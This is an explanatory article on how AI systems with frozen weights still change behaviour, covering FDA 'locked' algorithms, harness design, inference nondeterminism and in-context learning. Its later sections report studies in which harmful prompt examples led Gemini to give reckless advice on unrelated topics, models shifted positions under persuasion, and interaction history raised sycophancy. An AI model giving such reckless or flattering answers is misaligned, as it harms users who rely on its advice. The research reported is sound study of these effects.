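# How AI systems with frozen weights still change their behavior, and what "locked" means for them

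## What does it mean to call an AI system "locked"?

In medical-device regulation, a "locked" algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. By contrast, an "adaptive" algorithm keeps learning after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they are sold there, set out this distinction in 2019, when a typical medical AI product sorted images into categories. Many newer products use large language models, which generate text in response to text. A vendor can freeze such a model's weights, the numbers set during training, at release. The product can still answer the same question differently from one week to the next, because the answer also depends on the instructions, documents, saved notes and other software around the model.

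### The 2019 definition

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper published in April 2019, defines a locked algorithm in a footnote as one that gives "the same result each time" it receives the same input and that "does not change with use". The FDA's examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category.

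These are two conditions, and a program can meet one without the other. Repeatability is about two runs on the same input. A program that mixed a random number into its result would fail it even if nobody ever altered a line of the code. The condition about use is about what a run leaves behind: a program that kept a tally of past patients and moved its cut-off as the tally grew would fail here, even if two runs from the same tally always agreed. (Over the whole life of a product, repeatability nearly swallows the other condition, since an algorithm that changed with use would sooner or later give a new result for an old input. In the body of the paper the FDA in fact repeats only the repeatability condition, and describes a locked algorithm as applying a "fixed function".)

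Neither condition stops the manufacturer from changing the algorithm. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the agency, explained in a press statement issued with the paper (*Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.*) that manufacturers periodically trained their locked algorithms on new data and then checked the updated versions by hand. He mentioned two recent authorizations, one for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and one for alerting doctors to a possible stroke. Zagoudis (2019), writing in the trade press, identified them as IDx-DR and Viz.AI Contact. "Locked" therefore meant that the algorithm did not change between one deliberate release and the next.

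Classifiers of this kind met both conditions with almost no extra effort. The program takes one image as its only input, runs it through a fixed set of weights, and compares the resulting score with a fixed threshold. If it keeps no record of earlier patients, it applies the same arithmetic to the thousandth scan as to the first. This also made testing straightforward. FDA slides in *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a presentation hosted by the Food and Drug Law Institute, show how developers train several candidate models, select one, fix it, and measure its performance on data not used in training. The measurement also applies to the product on sale because the product uses the same function.

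Locking fixes a model's function but not its inputs, so its test results carry over only as long as the patients resemble the test data. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by the FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, still uses the 2019 definition. They write that developers lock a model to keep changes in its parameters from producing behavior that nobody has evaluated, but that its performance may still decay when the clinical environment shifts.

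### Learning, then updating

In the FDA's 2019 terms, an adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through "a defined learning process" with two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns from new cases how its behavior should change. In the updating stage, the new version goes into service. The same input may therefore produce different outputs before and after an update. Gottlieb gave the example of software that finds breast cancer lesions on mammograms and becomes more confident, or learns to tell subtypes apart, from the cases it processes in use. The FDA also listed fitting an algorithm to a local patient population or to a particular physician's preferences as possible aims.

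The agency treated locked and adaptive as the ends of a spectrum. In the slides that FDLI hosted, people make infrequent updates at the locked end, and computers make frequent updates at the adaptive end. Burgon and colleagues place their "adaptive" models in the middle because developers retrain them in distinct steps, each of which provides a clear point for evaluation. A continuously learning model would instead update with every new sample.

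*Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* (Connor, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study from the FDA's own laboratories, compares a locked model with retrained versions of it. The model predicts from a drug's chemical structure whether the drug will injure the liver. The locked version was trained on 753 drugs approved before 1997. The researchers sorted 249 later drugs into five groups by approval date, retrained the model step by step on a growing set of these groups, and tested each version on a group they had held back. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect classification, the locked model beat every retrained version on two of the five test groups, scoring 0.538 and 0.436, and came last on one, scoring 0.213. It did about as well as the retrained versions on the other two. Retraining changed the model without reliably improving it, and each retrained version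 was a fixed function until the next one replaced it.

The regulatory question at the time was how to handle new weights learned from new data. *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* calls this the "update problem" and contrasts authorizing only the version the manufacturer submitted with permitting an algorithm that can keep learning. In 2019, the FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes and which the regulator reviews in advance so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

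Many changes to a language-model product fit neither category. If an administrator rewrites an instruction and the answers change, the product no longer gives the same result for the same input, so it is not locked over that period. But no learning has taken place, so it is hard to call the product adaptive. A feature that saves notes from past conversations comes closer to a defined learning process, though whether it counts as one is debatable.

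### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant for questions about treatment guidelines. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) review assistants of this type, which combine a language model with guidelines and health records that the software looks up when someone asks a question. They judge that these assistants need a clinician's supervision. A nurse asks the assistant how long before a planned operation a patient should stop taking a certain blood thinner.

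The question first goes to ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness works from a configuration, which is everything the operator (here the hospital) sets around the model: prompts, settings, filters, rules for looking things up, the list of available tools and the model version. The configuration includes the system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before every user's input. The hospital's might read "answer only from approved guidelines, and cite the passage".

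Next the harness reads the stored state, which is the information the system has saved from earlier use, such as a note from last week that this nurse works on the cardiac ward. It then searches the retrieval index, a store of documents, and takes out the few passages that best match the question. The harness combines all of this with the question and the conversation so far into one long text, called the context.

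The context then goes to a model. Hospitals and small software firms mostly rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many different applications use, rather than train their own. The request specifies the model either by a snapshot, which refers to one dated version, or by an alias, a name that the vendor can later point to another version. In some products, a component called a router selects which of several models will answer.

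The model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe a model as "stateless and stochastic", meaning that it samples afresh on every call and has nothing from earlier calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. Anything that looks like memory in the product is therefore stored outside the model.

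If the right answer depends on the patient's kidney function, the model can't look it up itself because it only produces text, but it can output a request in an agreed format. The harness then runs a tool, here a query to the laboratory database, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A system in which the model chooses and carries out steps in this way is called an agent. A filter may check the final answer before the nurse sees it, and the harness may save a new note for next time.

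### Frozen weights fix one argument

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for the model's part in this. Write θ for the weights, C for the context and y₁, y₂, … for the pieces of the answer Y. Then

P_θ(Y | C) = P_θ(y₁ | C) × P_θ(y₂ | y₁, C) × P_θ(y₃ | y₁, y₂, C) × …

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the context and the pieces before it. The survey divides the context, C, into instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the user's request. An assembly function combines these parts again for each call.

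With θ frozen, P_θ is a fixed function, much as the FDA's 2019 paper required, except that it yields probabilities and not a single result. But it is a fixed function *of the context*, and the nurse supplied only one line of that. From the nurse's side, the behavior of the assistant at time t is

F_t(x) = f(x; weights, configuration_t, stored state_t, retrieved documents_t, tools_t, chance)

where x is the question. Freezing removes the subscript t from the weights and from nothing else.

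| Argument | In the hospital assistant | How it can come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor's trained model | Only through new training or a switch to another model |
| Configuration | System prompt, settings, model version | An administrator edits it |
| Stored state | Notes about staff and earlier questions | Ordinary use adds to it |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from the guideline collection | Staff add, revise or delete a guideline |
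| Tools | The laboratory query | The database owner alters the query or its output format |
| Chance | The random draw of each piece of text | It can differ between two runs a second apart |

The old classifier was the special case F(x) = f(x; weights, configuration), with a short configuration that shipped in the same package as the weights, so saying that its weights were frozen was nearly enough to say that it was locked. In the longer formula, chance can make the same question produce different results even when nothing has changed. Stored state can violate the condition that the system not change with use, because each conversation can alter what the next one starts from. People make the edits to prompts, documents and tools, so these edits are not obviously "change with use", but they still alter the result for the same question. They resemble the manufacturer's periodic updates of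 2019, except that the person making them may be a ward secretary uploading a file.

Much of the engineering effort now goes into the parts of an AI system that can change while the weights stay fixed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly build agents more by reorganizing the software around the model than by changing its weights, and that many of the largest gains in reliability involve no change to the base model. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers ship most agents with frozen models because continually updating the weights is expensive and complex. The paper's own method keeps the model frozen and accumulates experience in an external memory of skills. A frozen model can also perform better on a task because of its context alone, for instance when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which researchers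 call in-context learning. Its performance can presumably get worse by these routes too.

### Three things "locked" can claim

When someone calls the hospital's assistant locked, they may be making any of three claims.

*Frozen weights* means that the numbers inside the model are the same today as at release. The term describes only the model, which is one component of an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, a program that processes inputs to generate outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into something that people can use.

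In a *fixed system*, the whole configuration and the stored state stay the same, including the model version. To keep F_t constant, the operator must also freeze the document collection and whatever the tools return, which is hardly possible or even desirable for a live laboratory database. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource with no legal force, partly supports this reading. It describes a locked model as one that does not change with use because "its parameters or configuration cannot be updated". That wording does not cover stored notes and retrieved documents unless "configuration" is read very broadly.

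*Bounded behavior* means that the system's outputs stay within stated limits, whatever happens to its parts. Formally, for every question x in the intended range there is a set S(x) of acceptable answers, and F_t(x) falls in S(x) at all times t, or does so with some stated probability. The Singapore document uses "specification" for such a definition of desired behavior and "verification" for the work of justifying that the system meets it. The FDA's 2019 paper included a related idea, the "region of potential changes" that a manufacturer would draw around the original device, but that region limited planned modifications rather than individual answers.

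The hospital example shows that the claim about weights does little to support the other two. On Monday the nurse asks about the blood thinner, and the assistant answers "two days", citing the guideline. On Tuesday the pharmacy uploads a revised guideline, and on Wednesday the assistant answers the same question with "three days". The hospital wanted this particular change, but it shows that the system was not fixed, even though every weight stayed the same.

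Suppose the hospital also promised that the assistant would give a time interval only when an approved guideline contains one, and would otherwise refer the nurse to a pharmacist. On Thursday an administrator shortens the system prompt and deletes the sentence about referrals. On Friday a nurse asks about a newer drug that no guideline in the collection covers, and the assistant gives an interval pieced together from its training. Its behavior is now outside the limits the hospital promised, even though its weights haven't changed.

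A fixed system would not have guaranteed the limits either. If the hospital had frozen everything on Monday, the assistant would have kept citing a superseded guideline. Conversely, the vendor could replace the model and the answers might all stay within the limits. The only implication among the three is that a fixed system has frozen weights, since the model version is part of what the operator has fixed.

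So it matters which object a regulator examines. In August 2026 the FDA published a second discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invites comment and sets no policy. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, the agency is considering evaluating the final device as its maker has configured it for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

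## Does a model with frozen weights give the same answer to the same input?

A model with frozen weights usually doesn't give the same answer word for word, even when nobody changes the system. The system deliberately picks each piece of text at random. The way servers do arithmetic also introduces random variation as a side effect, even after the operator turns off the random picking.

### From scores to tokens

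Engineers call the pieces of text that a model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software then turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when high and more lopsided when low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

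| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. Changing only the temperature raises the chance of a refusal from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

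To draw a token, the software assigns each possible token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, generates a number in that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. So even sampling repeats exactly if the operator fixes the seed and everything else stays the same.

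Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. (Software generally treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.) In theory, greedy decoding gives one fixed answer, because the same weights and context produce the same scores, and so the same top token. That token joins the context, and the process repeats until the answer ends. A frozen model at temperature 0 should therefore pass the FDA's "same result" test.

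### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

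Every score is computed from long chains of such sums. A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, but when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, it can swap their order, and every later token is then generated from a different context. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes the variation that remains at temperature 0 to these near-ties, whereas sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain.

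Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changes in the order of additions mainly to changes in batch size. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together to save time. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), split up their sums differently for small and large batches. The same request may therefore go through a different order of additions on a quiet night than on a busy afternoon. A common explanation was that a GPU runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The paper rejects this as the main cause. Its code multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

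Whether the server is deterministic thus depends on what counts as its input. It returns the same outputs each time it handles the same complete set of requests, but a single user supplies only one of those requests and can't see the rest. The server lacks batch invariance, which *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines as producing the same bits for a request whatever the state of the batch, with the prompt, seed, weights and deployment held fixed.

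### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference is harmless, but it shows how a near-tie between possible next tokens can lead to different texts, and the difference can grow as the model writes more.

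Rewriting the kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers fixed this, because each request's additions then happen in the same order whatever the batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 60% longer than the standard software.

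The result shows that the variation came from the serving software, since the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule were the same in both conditions.

### How much answers vary in practice

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) compared gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, with a small Llama model run locally. The prompts fell into five categories, from loose requests for advice to tightly constrained translations. One set had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and the other had 25 prompts with 20 runs each. The main measure was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At temperature 0, it averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. Small rewordings of the prompt raised these figures to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a different answer (0.99 for both models).

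The fraction of distinct outputs doesn't show how often a run departs from the most common answer, so it can't support Nicholson's conclusion that gpt-4o-mini gives different outputs about a quarter of the time. The Feynman experiment would score only 0.08 by this measure, although 922 of its 1,000 completions differed from the most common one. Even when all the runs agree, the fraction is 1/20 or 1/30 rather than zero, so Llama's 0.09 means two or three distinct texts per prompt. The study also compares only wording, so it counts a harmless paraphrase as a difference. Its results do show that repeated answers often differ at temperature 0 and differ far more at 0.7.

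The local Llama result is odd because that model ran with fixed seeds and handled one request at a time, so other users' requests can't explain it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Servers commonly store the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. The study ran 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, also one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations when this reuse was off, but the reused and freshly computed paths diverged when it was on. For one model, they diverged in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. It is only a guess that Nicholson's runs used such a cache.

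This kind of cache is left over from earlier use, so it is also relevant to the FDA's other condition, that the algorithm not change with use. When the researchers restored the cache to its earlier state, the outputs repeated exactly.

Differences in wording matter less to the hospital's nurse than differences in substance, and newer studies measure the two separately. Xin and colleagues gave two open-weight models 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding throughout. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Accuracy barely changed across the three loads, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment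 at temperature 0, and every version was correct.

Small differences can grow more in agents, because one changed token can become a different tool call, which brings back a different result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each evaluation ten times without changing anything. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs, depending on the setup. Results varied less for a system that answers questions from a long-term memory. *MemCode* (2026) reports a spread of 0.84 percentage points over six runs at temperature 0, or 13 questions out of 1,540.

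### What repeatability costs

An organization that runs its own model can now get repeatable outputs in exchange for some speed. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used serving program vLLM, describes a mode in which outputs don't depend on the batch. In its example, this holds even at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed. The mode is in beta, is off by default, and carries a warning about speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang, a competing program, adopted the Thinking Machines kernels in 2025. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%.

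Xin and colleagues later got less favorable results for these modes, which took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the program, model and workload. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that a single request that needs determinism can also force its whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper observes that operators mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification, and these slowdowns may be why.

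Newer methods make deterministic serving faster, however. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks the tokens of requests that need determinism, and redoes any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. *Detent* fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving. Detent's guarantee covers one model on one deployment with one set of those values, so moving the same weights to different hardware can change the output again.

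A hospital that rents its model has much less choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls" at temperature 0. Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to many vendors' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default of 1.

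OpenAI (2023) told developers how to get "mostly deterministic" outputs by fixing a seed, and supplied a fingerprint that changed when its servers' configuration did. A user in a later forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Exact repeatability seems to have become harder to request from rented models since 2023, though it has become easier to achieve with self-hosted ones.

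### Noise and a moved distribution

Nicholson calls the variation between identical runs "baseline behavioural drift", but runs can vary without any drift. If a system's answers vary in the same proportions every week, its distribution of answers is stable and the differences between runs are noise. Drift is a change in those proportions.

Suppose the hospital asks its assistant the blood-thinner question 1,000 times on Monday, and 970 answers give "two days" while 30 refer the nurse to a pharmacist. A nurse who gets "two days" at nine and a referral at ten has seen random variation. If an administrator then edits the system prompt and 400 of 1,000 answers are referrals, the distribution of answers has changed. The nurse could have received those two answers in either case. A fault in the vendor's serving software could also change the distribution without altering the weights.

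This suggests a way to restate the FDA's condition. Write P_t(a | x) for the probability that the system gives answer a to question x at time t. "The same result each time" then becomes

P_t(a | x) = P_0(a | x) for every answer a, every question x in the intended range, and every time t.

The old image classifier put all the probability on one result, so the new condition is equivalent to the old one for that system. For a language model, the new condition allows random variation in the answers but not a change in their probabilities, which is presumably what most people who want a locked system are after. But applying the new condition requires some decisions that the 2019 wording didn't.

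The operator has to decide what counts as an answer. The distribution over exact texts is far too spread out to measure, but a few categories are enough if the answer is defined as the recommended interval, or as whether the assistant referred the nurse. The operator also has to specify the conditions of measurement, including load and temperature. Since load affects the output, P_t is an average over quiet and busy periods, and it could shift slightly when traffic grows, even if the system stays the same. A test at temperature 0 measures a different distribution from the one users get at temperature 1. *GYROval* cites an example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

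The condition must also hold for each question, not just for overall accuracy, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing the cache on mathematics problems corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

The restated condition is still weaker than the original. A locked classifier that misreads a scan misreads it every time, so a developer who finds the error can reproduce it. A language model with a stable distribution may give a nurse a dangerous interval once in 200 runs. That model would still count as unchanged, so an operator concerned about the dangerous answer needs a separate limit on its probability.

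Checking the condition also takes many runs, plus a statistical test for whether two samples differ. With the old classifier, replaying a stored image once could expose a change. An answer that comes up 8 times in 1,000, as "New York City" did, would not appear in any of 20 independent runs about 85% of the time.

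## Can a model learn from its context without any change to its weights?

A frozen model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, but this in-context learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. People therefore disagree about whether the model has changed or has only received a different input.

### A made-up labeling task

Suppose a ward clerk gives a model the following text, using two labels that the clerk has just invented:

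- "Bed 4 needs a pillow": tav
- "Bed 9 has chest pain": rom
- "The printer is out of paper": tav
- "Bed 2 can't breathe": rom
- "Bed 7 has collapsed":

A capable model will almost certainly complete the last line with "rom", because the examples suggest that "rom" marks an emergency. If the clerk swaps the labels in the first four lines, the answer becomes "tav". If the clerk deletes those lines, the model has no basis for choosing either label. The weights θ are the same in all three cases, and only the context C in P_θ(Y | C) differs.

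Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made in-context learning widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

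Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training. The clerk's task is mostly recognition, since the training text surely included plenty of passages that separate urgent messages from routine ones, and only the labels are new. Similarly, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) showed mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that if the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

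### The comparison with gradient descent

Developers normally set a model's weights by gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can make the same prediction as one such step. (Attention is the part of a language model that lets the computation for one token draw on the other tokens.)

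A small case shows how this works. Suppose the task is to predict y from x with the rule y = wx, where w starts at 0. There are two examples: x = 1 goes with y = 2, and x = 2 goes with y = 4. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.4, changes w by

Δw = (0.4 / 2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

For a new query x = 3, the updated rule predicts 2 × 3 = 6. An attention layer can get the same number without ever computing w. It multiplies the query by the x of each example to see how strongly they match, uses the result to weight that example's y, and adds everything up:

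(0.4 / 2) × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

Gradient descent and the attention layer compute the same sum in a different order. Gradient descent stores a new w for every later query, whereas the attention layer stores nothing, so it must process the examples again for the next query.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained layers of this type on many small regression problems, the trained layers either matched the construction's weights or behaved much like it. But the layers omitted a normalization step that standard attention includes, and the researchers expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

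Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for the same equivalence in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same update in any order, so if the model worked this way, the order of the examples in its prompt would not affect its output. They put eight examples from a news-classification task into ten different orders and found that the order affected in-context learning differently from gradient descent. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis for real language models.

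### An exact equivalence for one query

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. In each block of a language model, an attention layer first produces a list of numbers for the current token, and the next layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix W. Write a(x) for the list when the query x stands alone, and a(C, x) for the list when the context C comes before it. They asked what change ΔW to the weights would give the same result without the context:

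(W + ΔW) a(x) = W a(C, x)

Subtracting W a(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW a(x) = W [a(C, x) − a(x)]

One solution is

ΔW = W [a(C, x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

The formula works because a(x)ᵀ a(x) equals ‖a(x)‖², so the denominator cancels when ΔW multiplies a(x). It requires only that a(x) isn't zero. ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices that solve the equation.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and let a(x) = (1, 0) and a(C, x) = (1, 1). The context adds (0, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), the same result as the original W gives with the context. The rest of the block gets the same numbers either way, so its output is also the same.

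Dherin and colleagues also derived a fuller version for models with many blocks and checked it on a ten-layer model trained on regression problems. The ordinary computation and the one with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks.

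The hardware never computes ΔW, and there isn't one ΔW for the whole context. Take a second query with a(x′) = (0, 1), and suppose the context again adds (0, 1), so that a(C, x′) = (0, 2). The altered weights from the first query turn (0, 1) into (0, 1), not (0, 2), so the second query needs a different ΔW, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). A model would therefore need new altered weights for each token it writes, which is very different from a lasting update. Dherin and colleagues did fit a single fixed matrix that approximates the effect of a context across many queries, but they demonstrated it on a one-layer model trained on regression.

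The identity shows that, for a given query, a context can have the same effect as an edit to the weights. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, so it alone is not evidence that a model learns anything useful from its context.

### Harmful examples in the prompt

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can produce the same effect without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that earlier prompts of this kind both showed the model harmful answers and ended with an open slot for it to continue in the same way.

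To separate these, Liu and colleagues took eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports and placed them before an unrelated question. The advice was presented either as a series of prompts and responses for the model to continue or, with identical wording, as excerpts from documents to consult. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight and asked 64 questions after each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

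On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with the finance examples than with the finance documents, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions touch on money or physical danger, but the gap was about as large on the 35 that don't. On those, 28.6% of answers were misaligned with the finance examples and 1.1% with the finance documents. For instance, when a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model that had seen the examples recommended cutting off the user's social support.

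In a further test on Gemini, the researchers presented the advice as documents, with or without a request to continue the style and attitude of the text. They also substituted safe advice of the same length. The shares of misaligned answers on the 35 unrelated questions were:

| Text in the context | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful finance advice | 0.0% | 54.3% |
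| Harmful sports advice | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice on either topic | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The effect thus required both harmful text and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain this, since a model that obeys a request to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice. Still, the recklessness spread to subjects the advice didn't cover.

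Among other models given finance examples, Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. When the researchers gave Gemini a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence, its misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to none out of 105 in each of four conditions. They didn't test attacks designed to get around this defense.

### How answers shift during a session

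Harmful advice is an extreme case, but ordinary conversation and reading can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again with the text from the task still in the context.

In one version, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the figure rose to 72.7%. In another version, the model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, with nobody trying to persuade it, and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The shifts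 were smaller when the models did their own web research, between 1.7% and 10.8%. The models' actions also changed, though not always by the same amount as their stated views.

These figures include every changed answer, including any that would have changed through random sampling alone. Such random changes must have been rare for GPT-5 on the survey questions, since it changed only 1.7% of its answers after web research. There is no such comparison for the debates. The researchers also chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and positions on such borderline requests are probably easier to change than most.

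A changed answer isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has read good evidence should take it into account. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, tests whether models can distinguish evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey topic. This didn't consistently reduce the shifts, which suggests that the models were responding more to the general slant of the text than to particular evidence.

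Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured a smaller effect with a clearer baseline. Twelve models judged whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged every item several times in a fresh conversation, and again after a series of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the next one toward the majority answer by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as strong on items the model was initially unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty. However, Temkit's software couldn't classify about 7% of the responses, and the effect almost disappears under the least favorable assumption about them.

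Real users' conversations can similarly change a model's behavior. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and had five models give personal advice with and without this history. With the history in the context, overly agreeable answers rose by 25% for Llama 4 Scout but didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1. An artificial history unrelated to the user raised Llama's figure by 15%, so much of the increase may have come simply from the context being long.

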